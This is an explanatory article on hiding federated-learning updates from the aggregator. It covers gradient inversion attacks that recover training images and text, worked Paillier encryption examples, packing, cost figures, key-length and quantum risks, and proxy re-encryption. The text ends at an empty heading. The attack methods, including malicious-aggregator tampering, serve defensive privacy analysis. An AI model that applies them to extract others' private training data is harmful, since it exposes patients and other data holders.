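# Homomorphic encryption with proxy re-encryption for hiding local models from the aggregator in federated learning

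## What an aggregator can learn from local updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately. Each participant trains on its own records and sends only the result, called a local update, to a central server, the aggregator, which combines the updates into a global model. Hospitals and financial firms are interested in this method because they often cannot pool their records. Although the raw data stays with the participants, their local updates can still reveal it. Homomorphic encryption addresses this by letting the aggregator add updates that it cannot read. Proxy re-encryption converts a ciphertext from one party's key to another's without decrypting it, so participants with different keys can contribute to the same sum.

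### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, describe the usual cycle:

1. The aggregator sends the participants the current global model, which is a long list of numbers, the weights.
2. Each participant trains this model further on its own data.
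3. Participant $i$ sends back its local update $w_i$.
4. The aggregator combines the updates into a new global model, and the next round starts from there.

The update can take more than one form. Under FedSGD, the simplest variant, a participant takes one batch of examples and sends the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the model's error changes as that weight changes. Under FedAvg, the variant that most real deployments build on, it takes many training steps first and then sends the retrained model or the difference from the old one. In either case the aggregator computes a weighted average:

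$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i w_i$$

The $\alpha_i$ are fixed numbers that add up to one, typically each participant's share of the training examples. Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and after local training their values for one model weight are 2, 1 and 3, respectively. The new global value of that weight is $0.1 \cdot 2 + 0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 3 = 2.3$.

This function is linear. The aggregator multiplies each update by a known constant and adds the results, without multiplying updates together or comparing them. An encryption scheme that supports addition and multiplication by known constants is therefore enough. The constants can stay unencrypted, as they do by default in *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023), though the aggregator may then learn the relative sizes of the datasets. An average also gives one badly behaved participant a lot of influence, and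 the usual remedies, such as taking a median or trimming extreme values, need comparisons, which are not linear. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues consider it unclear whether those remedies are compatible with existing private aggregation methods.

### Reading an input off a gradient

A gradient may reveal information about the data used to compute it. In 2015, Shokri and Shmatikov proposed a system in which participants shared only a selection of their parameters. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that even this may leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning via Homomorphic Re-Encryption* (2019) restates their simplest case, a single neuron.

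The neuron receives inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, computes $z = \sum_k W_k x_k + b$ from its weights $W_k$ and its bias $b$, and outputs $\hat{y} = f(z)$ for some activation function $f$. The correct answer is $y$, and the error is $J = (\hat{y} - y)^2$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_k} = 2(\hat{y} - y)\, f'(z)\, x_k, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = 2(\hat{y} - y)\, f'(z).$$

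The two expressions differ only by the factor $x_k$, so dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\partial J / \partial W_k}{\partial J / \partial b} = x_k.$$

Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the inputs whenever the bias gradient is not zero. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the common factor is −0.4, the participant sends −1.2 and −2.0 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Anyone who sees these values can divide the first two by the third to get 3 and 5. The aggregator needs neither the label $y$ nor the current weights. Sending the parameter changes after one step instead of the gradients does not hide the inputs, because the learning rate multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

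Real networks have many neurons and handle many examples at once. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, write out what happens in a first layer whose neurons each see the whole input. Let $x^{(i)}$ now stand for the $i$-th example in the batch, and let $c_{ij}$ measure how strongly the error on that example depends on neuron $j$. The weight gradient of neuron $j$ is $\sum_i c_{ij} x^{(i)}$ and its bias gradient is $\sum_i c_{ij}$, so the ratio is a blend of examples:

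$$\frac{\sum_i c_{ij}\, x^{(i)}}{\sum_i c_{ij}}$$

Some of the blending weights can be negative, and the result often doesn't look like a valid input. But the common ReLU activation outputs zero whenever $z$ is negative, and an example adds nothing to a neuron's gradient when the neuron outputs zero for it. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the sum has one term and the ratio again returns that example exactly.

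### What attacks recover from larger networks

Gradient inversion is the general name for reconstructing training data from gradients. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi extend the single-neuron trick by peeling. Their attack divides gradients to find the examples that some neuron isolates, works out each one's label, computes what that example must have contributed to the whole gradient, and subtracts it. The subtraction can leave another neuron with only one remaining example, and the process repeats until no neuron isolates anything new. The shares of a batch that an honest-but-curious aggregator recovers this way, from a single update, fall steeply with batch size:

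| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The test conditions favor the attacker, since the network has two layers and 1,000 neurons and the participant sends the gradient of one batch under FedSGD. The paper describes the target as an honestly trained network, but the passive tests used random starting weights, so the figures fit the first round of training better than later rounds. Extending the attack to FedAvg, or to the convolutional first layers common in image models, remains future work. Even so, anyone with rare cases in their data should be concerned, because the peeling stalled after 61 images in a batch of 256, and those 61 were overwhelmingly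 the atypical ones.

Where the first layer does not expose its inputs so directly, the aggregator has to search for them. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient this guess would produce in the current global model, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the client's. This mostly fails against modern image models. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked five image classifiers at 224 by 224 pixels, with one image per batch and the correct label supplied. They recovered something recognisable only from Swin-T, a coarse outline with roughly the right colours, and with a second image in the batch they recovered only noise. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that larger batches, higher resolution and better-trained models all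 make the search harder. FedAvg does too. Even when the aggregator knew every local training setting, the best reconstructions of small CIFAR-100 images scored about 0.53 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

These results do not contradict the peeling attack, because they concern different networks and small changes to a network can greatly affect its vulnerability. Valadi and colleagues found that moving the normalisation step inside each block of ResNet-18, an older image network, decided whether the attack worked. They tested one target image per setting and did not give the attacker an image generator trained on similar data, which can make attacks considerably stronger. They also warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they could break. The Swedish data protection authority has already had to assess this risk, in a pilot where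 two healthcare providers trained a joint model to predict readmission after heart failure. It concluded that local weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could extract, and the project went no further. The pilot used tabular data, so the image results provide little evidence about its risk.

The results for text are less reassuring. Language models use a finite vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can test candidate tokens. DAGER (2024) checks whether a token's vector lies in the space that the first-layer gradient spans. This check can no longer tell tokens apart once the batch holds as many tokens as the vectors have dimensions (*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, 2026). Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, overcome this limit by splitting the gradient by attention head, assembling plausible sentences from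 the tokens that fit, and then picking the few sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed one. They attacked GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B as an honest-but-curious aggregator under FedSGD. Reconstruction was strong at 16 texts per batch, and they still recovered some meaningful text at 128. In one small batch of film reviews, SOMP returned "This sequel is quite lack of choreography" word for word, while DAGER produced a garbled line about money.

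Peeling also works on text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* reports that removing the contribution of sentences already recovered reveals others hidden in the mixture. Keeping the batch size secret helps little because an attacker can typically infer it from the rank of a layer's gradient if nobody has added noise, according to *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026).

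All of this assumes that the aggregator sends out the correct model. A malicious aggregator that departs from the protocol can learn much more. In one attack that Guo and colleagues tested, it inserts an extra layer of 1,000 neurons at the front of the network, each switching on at a different threshold of, say, image brightness. When only one image falls between two neighbouring thresholds, subtracting the two neurons' gradients isolates that image's contribution, and the ratio from the single-neuron case then recovers the image. With a batch of 64 ImageNet images, this attack recovered 61 exactly. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) hides the tampering in a pretrained model that participants download once. The participants then train only a few small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA, and the tampering causes each column of one matrix's gradient to carry mostly one chosen token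 or image patch.

The risk from such attacks depends on whether participants inspect the model. Guo and colleagues consider the attacks impractical because participants can inspect the model and spot the changes. Sami and colleagues reply, in effect, that people download pretrained models without any formal check and that training often runs in the background at night. Each view is probably right for some participants. A consortium of hospitals could agree to inspect every model, but a phone owner will not.

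The evidence as a whole shows that exposure depends on the model architecture, the batch size and the number of local steps, not that every update exposes its data. Few participants can assess these details for themselves, and the details may change from one project to the next. If the updates are encrypted and the aggregator holds no key, these factors no longer matter, because the aggregator never has an individual gradient to invert.

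### Encryption, and what it can keep from the aggregator

In public-key encryption, each key holder has a public key and a matching private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message into a ciphertext, but decrypting it requires the private key.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on ciphertexts. In an additively homomorphic scheme, someone who holds only ciphertexts of $v$ and $w$ can produce a ciphertext of $v + w$. Repeated addition gives a ciphertext of $k \cdot v$ for any known whole number $k$. The aggregator can therefore compute the weighted average, with the $\alpha_i$ scaled up to whole numbers, while every $w_i$ stays encrypted. Most designs that use re-encryption build on Paillier's 1999 scheme or a close relative of it.

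Claims of "privacy" often don't distinguish what is hidden from the aggregator. A design can hide each local update, which gradient inversion needs. It can also hide the global model during training. Many older secure aggregation protocols reveal this model, because participants add random masks that cancel in the sum and the aggregator sees the total. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues trace this design to wireless sensor networks, where the party that collects the readings also wants the result. In federated learning the participants need the result, and the aggregator can pass along an encrypted average without reading it. Withholding the current model also hampers the search attack, which needs the model to compute trial gradients, but it doesn't hinder simple division.

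The third is the finished model. The aggregator may have a legitimate claim to it, for instance if it will run the model as a service, in which case the participants can decrypt the last average and hand it over. The participants see the global model in every round, and a model or a sum of updates can leak information about others' data even when no single update does.

### Why one key for everyone is not enough

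The simplest arrangement gives all participants the same private key and gives the aggregator none. This hides local models from the aggregator as long as nobody colludes by pooling keys and messages with another party. The aggregator has everyone's ciphertexts and every participant has the key to decrypt them, so one dishonest participant working with the aggregator exposes everyone else's local models, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge of their own default setup. Even without the aggregator's help, a participant who intercepts another's ciphertext can read it, so such systems need a separate secure channel for each participant.

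Collusion of this kind is plausible. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning via Homomorphic Re-Encryption* describes two ways it could happen: the company that runs the server may enrol its own participant, or it may corrupt an existing one, which is generally easier than corrupting another cloud provider.

No encryption scheme can protect a participant's update when all the other participants collude and can see the average. In a federation of two, the first participant knows the average $w$, its own update $w_1$ and the constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, so it can compute the other's update as $(w - \alpha_1 w_1)/\alpha_2$. Colluders in a larger federation can do the same subtraction. The security definition that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues adopt allows this, because it requires only that colluders learn nothing beyond what they can infer from the result and their own inputs.

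Giving each participant its own key pair removes the shared secret, but ordinary additively homomorphic schemes can add only ciphertexts under the same key. Proxy re-encryption can get around this limit. A proxy, which may be the aggregator or a second server, holds a re-encryption key that converts a ciphertext under one party's key (the delegator's) into a ciphertext of the same message under another's (the delegatee's), without revealing the message to the proxy. A system can use this to convert all the updates to one common key before adding them, or to convert the encrypted total into a form that each participant can decrypt with its own private key. The proxy and the delegatee must not collude, because the proxy could convert anything the delegator encrypts and the delegatee could then decrypt it.

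## Adding updates under one shared Paillier key

Phong and colleagues' 2017 system used the simplest arrangement, in which all participants share one private key and the aggregator has none. They built one version with Paillier encryption and another with a lattice-based scheme. Later designs with re-encryption often keep the Paillier-style arithmetic but change who holds which key.

### Paillier's scheme

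The scheme works with remainders: $a \bmod N$ is what remains after dividing $a$ by $N$.

To generate keys, the key holder picks two large primes $p$ and $q$ of equal length and computes

$$n = pq, \qquad g = n + 1, \qquad \lambda = \operatorname{lcm}(p-1,\, q-1), \qquad \mu = \lambda^{-1} \bmod n.$$

Here lcm is the least common multiple, and $\mu$ is the number for which $\lambda\mu$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $n$. The public key is $(n, g)$ and the private key is $(\lambda, \mu)$. Paillier allowed other choices of $g$, but encryption takes less computation with $g = n+1$. Anyone who can factor $n$ into $p$ and $q$ can compute the private key.

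To encrypt a whole number $m$ between 0 and $n-1$, the sender picks a random $r$ that shares no factor with $n$ and computes

$$c = g^m \cdot r^n \bmod n^2.$$

To decrypt, the key holder computes

$$m = L(c^\lambda \bmod n^2)\cdot \mu \bmod n, \qquad \text{where } L(u) = \frac{u-1}{n}.$$

Since $g = 1+n$, expanding $g^m$ gives $1 + mn$ plus terms divisible by $n^2$, which vanish modulo $n^2$. Anyone could read $m$ from $1 + mn$, so only the factor $r^n$ in the ciphertext hides it. Decryption raises the ciphertext to the power $\lambda$, which removes that factor because $r^{n\lambda}$ leaves remainder 1 modulo $n^2$ for every permitted $r$. The function $L$ then extracts $m\lambda$ from the result, $1 + m\lambda n$, and multiplying by $\mu$ cancels the $\lambda$.

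Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their messages, because the messages sit in the exponent of $g$:

$$c_1 c_2 = g^{m_1} r_1^n \cdot g^{m_2} r_2^n = g^{m_1+m_2} (r_1 r_2)^n \pmod{n^2}.$$

The product of the two ciphertexts has the form of a fresh encryption of $m_1 + m_2$ with random value $r_1 r_2$. To multiply an encrypted message by a known constant $k$, the aggregator raises its ciphertext to the power $k$, which gives $c^k = g^{km}(r^k)^n$. With these two operations, the aggregator can compute an encryption of the weighted average.

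The random value also prevents guessing. Without it, an aggregator could encrypt 0, 1, 2 and so on under the public key and compare the results with what a participant sent. Paillier's security depends on the decisional composite residuosity assumption, which is that nobody without the private key can tell numbers of the form $r^n$ from other numbers modulo $n^2$. The best known attack is to factor $n$.

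### A sum of three updates

Take $p = 5$ and $q = 7$. Then $n = 35$, $n^2 = 1225$ and $g = 36$. The least common multiple of 4 and 6 is $\lambda = 12$, and $\mu = 3$ because $12 \cdot 3 = 36$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 35. Three participants encrypt the updates 3, 5 and 9:

| Update $m$ | Random $r$ | $g^m \bmod 1225$ | $r^{35} \bmod 1225$ | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 106 | 18 | 683 |
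| 5 | 3 | 176 | 607 | 257 |
| 9 | 4 | 316 | 324 | 709 |

The aggregator receives 683, 257 and 709. It multiplies the first two and gets 356 modulo 1225, then multiplies by the third and gets 54. It sends 54 to the participants, who decrypt it:

$$54^{12} \bmod 1225 = 1016, \qquad L(1016) = \frac{1015}{35} = 29, \qquad 29 \cdot 3 \bmod 35 = 17.$$

This is $3 + 5 + 9$. To count the first participant's update twice, the aggregator squares 683 to get 989, which decrypts to 6. If that participant had drawn $r = 3$ instead of 2, the same update would have encrypted to 642, so equal updates don't produce recognisably equal ciphertexts.

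### Fractions, negative numbers and packing

Weights and gradients are usually fractions, but Paillier encrypts whole numbers. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, in which participants multiply every value by an agreed scale, round it, and divide by the scale after decryption. With a scale of 1,000, the value 0.0137 becomes 14. The aggregator's weighting constants need a scale too, and the two scales multiply. If 0.25 is encoded as 25, the weighted sum is 100,000 times too large, so the participants divide it by 100,000. Rounding loses little accuracy when the scale is large. In *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata*, Ben Ali, Péninou and colleagues (2026) used a scale of one billion to group participants with similar data and got the same results as without encryption.

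Negative numbers go at the top of the range, with $-v$ stored as $n - v$. In the small example, $-4$ becomes 31, and $9 + 31 = 40$ leaves remainder 5, the correct sum. After decrypting, participants read 0 to 17 as positive and 18 to 34 as $-17$ to $-1$. The example's sum of 17 is therefore the largest the toy key can hold. Participants would read a sum of 18 as $-17$, with no sign of the error.

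A real modulus leaves far more room than one number needs. A 2048-bit $n$ can hold a message of more than 600 decimal digits, so encrypting a single 32-bit value under it wastes nearly all the space. Packing puts several values side by side in one message. Suppose one participant has the values 47 and 85, another has 68 and 31, and each value gets a slot three digits wide:

$$047\,085 + 068\,031 = 115\,116$$

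One addition has produced both sums, 115 and 116. With slots only two digits wide, the calculation would be $4785 + 6831 = 11616$. The lower slot would hold 16 instead of 116, and the carried digit would raise the upper slot from 115 to 116. Each slot therefore needs spare space at the top. To add $N$ values of $k$ bits without overflow, each slot needs $k + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ bits, plus the length of any constant by which the aggregator multiplies. With 32-bit values and 15 spare bits, each slot is 47 bits wide and can hold the sum of up to 32,768 values. A 2048-bit modulus then holds 43 values and a 3072-bit modulus holds 65.

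Storing $-v$ as $n - v$ fails inside a slot, because the borrowing spills over into the other slots. According to *SenseCrypt* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a well-known packing method, BatchCrypt (2020), ran into this problem. It used two's complement, the format in which computers normally store negative numbers, and later researchers found that adding numbers in this format could overflow often and reduce accuracy. It is simpler to add a fixed offset that makes every value non-negative. If all values lie between $-50$ and 50, each participant adds 50 before encrypting, and after decrypting a sum of ten updates everyone subtracts 500. The participants then need to know how many updates went into the sum, which matters when some drop out halfway.

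### The 2017 system

The participants in Phong and colleagues' system share a key pair, and the aggregator stores the global model only in encrypted form. Training goes as follows:

1. One participant chooses starting weights $W$, encrypts them and sends them to the aggregator.
2. A participant downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them with the shared private key.
3. It computes a gradient $G$ on a batch of its own data, multiplies it by $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and uploads the encrypted result.
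4. The aggregator adds this to the stored weights without decrypting either:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(W) \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(-\eta G) = \mathrm{Enc}(W - \eta G).$$

The aggregator adds each upload to a running total as soon as it arrives, so this is asynchronous gradient descent rather than the round-by-round averaging of FedAvg. The spare bits therefore have to cover every upload since someone last encrypted the weights afresh, not just the uploads of one round.

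The system matches the accuracy of ordinary training on the combined data because the participants decrypt the same weights that the unencrypted procedure would have produced, apart from rounding. Differential privacy instead protects data by adding noise to what participants share, which usually reduces accuracy.

The Paillier version sends roughly 2.9 times as much data as unencrypted training. Each 32-bit value takes up 47 bits when packed into a message, and a ciphertext is twice as long as the message it can hold because it is a number modulo $n^2$. The ratio is therefore $2 \cdot 47/32 \approx 2.9$, whatever the key length. For a small network for classifying handwritten digits, with 109,386 weights and biases, an upload grows from about 0.44 to 1.3 megabytes.

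The security of the lattice version rests on a different problem, called learning with errors. An attacker sees many linear equations in some secret numbers, but each equation is off by a small random amount, which makes the secret very hard to recover. The ciphertext of a whole vector consists of 3,000 numbers shared by all the values, plus one number for each value, and all of these numbers are 77 bits long. For the digit network, this comes to about 2.5 times the unencrypted size, slightly less than with Paillier. The aggregator adds ciphertexts entry by entry. The errors add up too, so the designers must leave enough room for decryption to round them away. Encryption multiplies and adds fairly short numbers, whereas Paillier raises a number to an exponent thousands of bits long.

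Phong and colleagues judged the overhead tolerable for both versions. That is fair for a network of that size, but image models now considered small have a hundred times as many weights.

### What Paillier aggregation costs now

Ben Ali and colleagues timed three ways of protecting a vector of 5,120 numbers on an ordinary workstation. The first was Paillier with a 2048-bit key, with each number encrypted separately. The second was CKKS, a lattice-based scheme that packs thousands of approximate numbers into each ciphertext. The third was secure aggregation with random masks.

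| Step | Masks | CKKS | Paillier, unpacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant masks or encrypts | 2.5 ms | 9.0 ms | 58.3 s |
| Aggregator adds 100 vectors | 0.3 ms | 12.4 ms | 2.0 s |
| Participant decrypts | not needed | 1.8 ms | 37.9 s |
| Size of one upload | 0.04 MB | 0.70 MB | 2.5 MB |

CKKS encrypted more than 6,000 times faster than Paillier, but the comparison is unfair to Paillier because only CKKS packed its values. One Paillier encryption took about 11 milliseconds. With 43 values packed into each message, the participant would need 120 encryptions instead of 5,120 and would finish in about 1.4 seconds. That is still about 150 times slower than CKKS, but the upload would shrink to about 0.06 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the CKKS ciphertext under the settings in this test.

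Encrypting all of ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million weights, took about 10 seconds with CKKS. Ben Ali and colleagues considered Paillier too computationally demanding for the full model and reported no time for it. At 11 milliseconds per encryption, each participant would need about 35 hours per round, or 49 minutes with packing. A consortium that trains overnight and exchanges updates a few times could accept 49 minutes, but most others could not.

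Li and colleagues measured Paillier encryption at 0.37 seconds per value, or more than an hour for 10,000 values, which is over thirty times slower than the previous measurement. Their ciphertexts were 768 bytes long, which corresponds to a 3072-bit key. The longer key should account for a factor of about three and a half, and the rest of the slowdown probably comes from software and hardware. These differences make published Paillier timings hard to compare, and when a benchmark shows another scheme running much faster than Paillier, part of the gap may be due to a slow Paillier library.

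The same caution applies to *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), which reports that 2048-bit Paillier is about 34 times slower than the paper's own masking scheme at 1,000 participants. The paper measured Paillier with ten participants and extrapolated to 1,000.

*SenseCrypt* nevertheless uses Paillier rather than CKKS. To reduce overhead, each participant encrypts only the weights that most affect its model's error. With CKKS, participants would have to pack these scattered weights into vectors, and because each participant selects different weights, the positions would not line up for addition. Encrypting each weight separately would avoid this, but a CKKS ciphertext for one number takes 333,324 bytes, over 400 times as much as with Paillier. Even with selective encryption, one participant in a test on small photographs spent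 on average 7 seconds training, 87 seconds encrypting and 57 seconds decrypting. The aggregator also sees the remaining weights unencrypted, and the evidence that they reveal little comes from testing known attacks, so it is weaker for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

*Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) describes a general move from early Paillier systems to ones that pack parameters together before encrypting. Precomputation can also speed Paillier up considerably. The slow part of encryption, $r^n$, does not depend on the update, so a participant can compute a stock of these factors while its processor is idle. Encrypting the update then takes only a couple of multiplications. The participant must use each factor only once. If it uses the same $r$ for two values, the aggregator can divide one ciphertext by the other to get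 $1 + (m_1 - m_2)n$, which reveals the difference between the values.

The other is hardware. Each ciphertext is independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) or a purpose-built chip can compute thousands at once. But in the timings above, the participant spent 96 seconds encrypting and decrypting, while the aggregator spent only 2 seconds adding up the vectors of a hundred participants. Accelerators in the aggregator's data centre therefore help little, and the hospitals and phones that do most of the work often have none. The aggregator has more work if it also applies the weighting constants, since each requires raising a ciphertext to a power. Participants can avoid this by multiplying their updates by their own record counts before encrypting.

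### How long the key must be

Anyone who factors $n$ can recover the private key, as in RSA, a widely used encryption scheme whose public key also contains a product of two primes. Guidance on RSA key sizes therefore applies to Paillier. A key gives $k$ bits of security if an attack takes about $2^k$ steps. By the usual conversion, a 1024-bit modulus gives about 80 bits of security, a 2048-bit modulus 112 and a 3072-bit modulus 128. US federal guidance has required at least 112 bits of security for new encryption since 2014.

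Two factorizations in September 2026 made the case against 1024-bit keys much more concrete. On 3 September, a team at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number that was a long-standing public challenge. *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of an 862-bit key at about 74 bits. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Devin, built and ran the software, and that the work took about three weeks from the first prompt to the answer and used roughly $400,000 of computing. On 19 September, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*, having found them with Anthropic's Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this run took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time.

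Both teams used the number field sieve, the standard factoring method for decades, and AI adapted it to modern hardware and ran it. The *Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates that a 1024-bit modulus would now cost about $30 million to factor. Then in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, while keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

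Thirty million dollars to factor a modulus is too much for most people who want to read a participant's data. But a federation under one shared key is an unusually good target, because factoring that one modulus exposes every update from every participant in every round that used it. The aggregator also receives all the ciphertexts as part of its job and can keep them until factoring becomes cheaper.

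The *Scenario-Based Evaluation* puts factoring a 2048-bit modulus around $10^{11}$ times beyond what classical computers can do. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, lists it as about $3.5 \cdot 10^{10}$ times harder than the 896-bit record. A factor of three hardly matters at this distance, but a better algorithm could. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, though without "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Experts who spoke to Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

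A 2048-bit key is enough against any known classical attack, but a 3072-bit key is better for data that must stay secret for a long time. The larger key makes each encryption about 3.4 times slower. Each plaintext also holds 50% more values, so the encryption time per value slightly more than doubles and the upload stays the same size.

### What a quantum computer would do

A longer modulus offers little protection against a large quantum computer. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, factors numbers in time that grows only moderately with their length, so adding bits slows the attacker about as much as it slows the participants. Once the attacker has $p$ and $q$, it can compute $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as in the key generation above and decrypt every ciphertext it has stored.

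No such machine exists yet, but estimates of its required size keep falling. In 2012 researchers expected that breaking a 2048-bit key would take a billion physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, and *Is RSA broken?* gives a 2025 estimate of less than one million. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes more recent results that could mean such a machine arrives even sooner. US standards are due to deprecate 2048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035.

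Medical records remain sensitive for decades, so hospitals should consider that someone could record updates today and decrypt them in 2040. For them, the lattice version of the 2017 system looks better than the Paillier version, since no one has found a quantum algorithm that solves learning with errors efficiently. But lattices have also come under scrutiny. CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers that examines reported breaks, has published an initial assessment of findings by Anthropic on lattice cryptography. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the findings and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Its confidence applies to those standards, not to homomorphic schemes, whose designers choose different parameters to leave room for addition. Anyone who relies on such a scheme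 should have its parameters checked again.

### One private key in many hands

None of this helps if the aggregator can simply obtain the private key. In the worked example, the aggregator holds the second participant's ciphertext, 257. The first participant holds $\lambda = 12$ and $\mu = 3$, because it needs them to decrypt the sum. If it gives these two numbers to the aggregator, the aggregator computes

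$$257^{12} \bmod 1225 = 876, \qquad L(876) = 25, \qquad 25 \cdot 3 \bmod 35 = 5,$$

and has the second participant's update. With 3072-bit keys this takes a fraction of a second per ciphertext. The promise that "no information is leaked to the server" therefore depends on every single participant keeping the key from the aggregator, and each new member of the federation adds another party that could give it away.

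The other participants could not detect this collusion, because the aggregator still adds ciphertexts correctly, the colluding participant still trains, and the messages they exchange with everyone else look normal. The shared key also decrypts every ciphertext the aggregator has saved, so earlier updates are exposed too. Replacing the key regularly limits how much one leak exposes, but the colluding participant receives each new key along with everyone else.

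The asynchronous schedule of the 2017 system can also expose one participant's update to another without the aggregator's help. A participant can download and decrypt the weights before and after someone else's upload. If only one upload arrived in between, the difference is exactly $-\eta G$, and dividing its entries can recover training inputs as it does for a single neuron. Adding up a whole round of updates before anyone decrypts prevents this if enough participants contribute.

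In *SenseCrypt*, Li and colleagues acknowledge the shared-key problem and propose taking the private key away from the participants. A separate server generates the keys, gives the participants only the public one, decrypts each total and sends out the result. They prove that an aggregator colluding with participants cannot isolate one honest participant's update as long as the group contains at least two honest participants. But the proof assumes that the key server is trustworthy. If it colludes with the aggregator, the two can read every participant's update, so the federation now depends on the honesty of one outside organisation instead of all its members.

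Paillier's addition doesn't work if each participant has a separate key pair. If one participant's modulus is 35 and another's is 77, the first sends a number modulo $35^2$ and the second a number modulo $77^2$. The aggregator can multiply the two, but decrypting the product with either private key won't give the sum of the updates. The aggregator needs both ciphertexts under the same key before it can add the updates.

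## Converting a ciphertext from one key to another

*Divertible Protocols and Atomic Proxy Cryptography* (Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss, 1998) presented a method for converting a ciphertext from one key to another a year before Paillier's scheme appeared. The method was unrelated to homomorphic addition. One intended use was to let a mail system forward an encrypted message to someone who holds a different key. If the mail system decrypted the message and encrypted it again, it could read the message, so the scheme instead lets an untrusted proxy convert the ciphertext without decrypting it.

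### The 1998 scheme

All users share a large prime $p$ and a number $g$. The powers of $g$ modulo $p$ repeat after $q$ steps, where $q$ is also prime, so exponents matter only modulo $q$. The delegator, who holds the original key, picks a private number $a$ and publishes $g^a$. The delegatee, for whom the proxy converts ciphertexts, picks a private number $b$ and publishes $g^b$. Computing $a$ from $g^a$ is the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible on ordinary computers when $p$ is large enough.

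To encrypt $m$ for the delegator, the sender picks a random $r$ and computes

$$(m \cdot g^r,\; g^{ar}) \pmod p.$$

The factor $g^r$ hides the message. To remove it, the delegator raises the second part to the power $1/a$ (the inverse of $a$ modulo $q$), which gives $g^r$, and then divides the first part by $g^r$.

Only the second part depends on the recipient's key. The proxy therefore leaves the first part alone and raises the second to the re-encryption key $b/a$:

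$$(g^{ar})^{b/a} = g^{br}.$$

The result, $(m \cdot g^r, g^{br})$, is what the sender would have produced for the delegatee with the same $r$. The conversion takes one exponentiation, which is less computation than decrypting and encrypting again.

For example, take $p = 23$ and $g = 2$. Since $2^{11} = 2048$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 23, exponents work modulo 11. Let the keys be $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the random exponent $r = 7$ and the message $m = 4$. Then $g^r = 2^7 \equiv 13 \pmod{23}$, so the first part of the ciphertext is $4 \cdot 13 = 52 \equiv 6 \pmod{23}$. The second part is $2^{21} \equiv 12 \pmod{23}$. The inverse of 3 modulo 11 is 4, so the re-encryption key is $5 \cdot 4 = 20 \equiv 9 \pmod{11}$. The proxy computes $12^9 \bmod 23 = 4$, which turns $(6, 12)$ into $(6, 4)$. The inverse of 5 modulo 11 is 9, so the delegatee computes $4^9 \bmod 23 = 13$ and divides 6 by 13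 modulo 23 to recover the message, 4.

Blaze and colleagues proved that outsiders who see the public keys, the ciphertext and the re-encryption keys cannot recover the message unless they can solve the Diffie–Hellman problem, which is to compute $g^{xy}$ from $g^x$ and $g^y$. They therefore suggested that users could publish their re-encryption keys, but the proof does not cover the delegatee, who is not an outsider.

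### What the delegatee and the proxy can compute together

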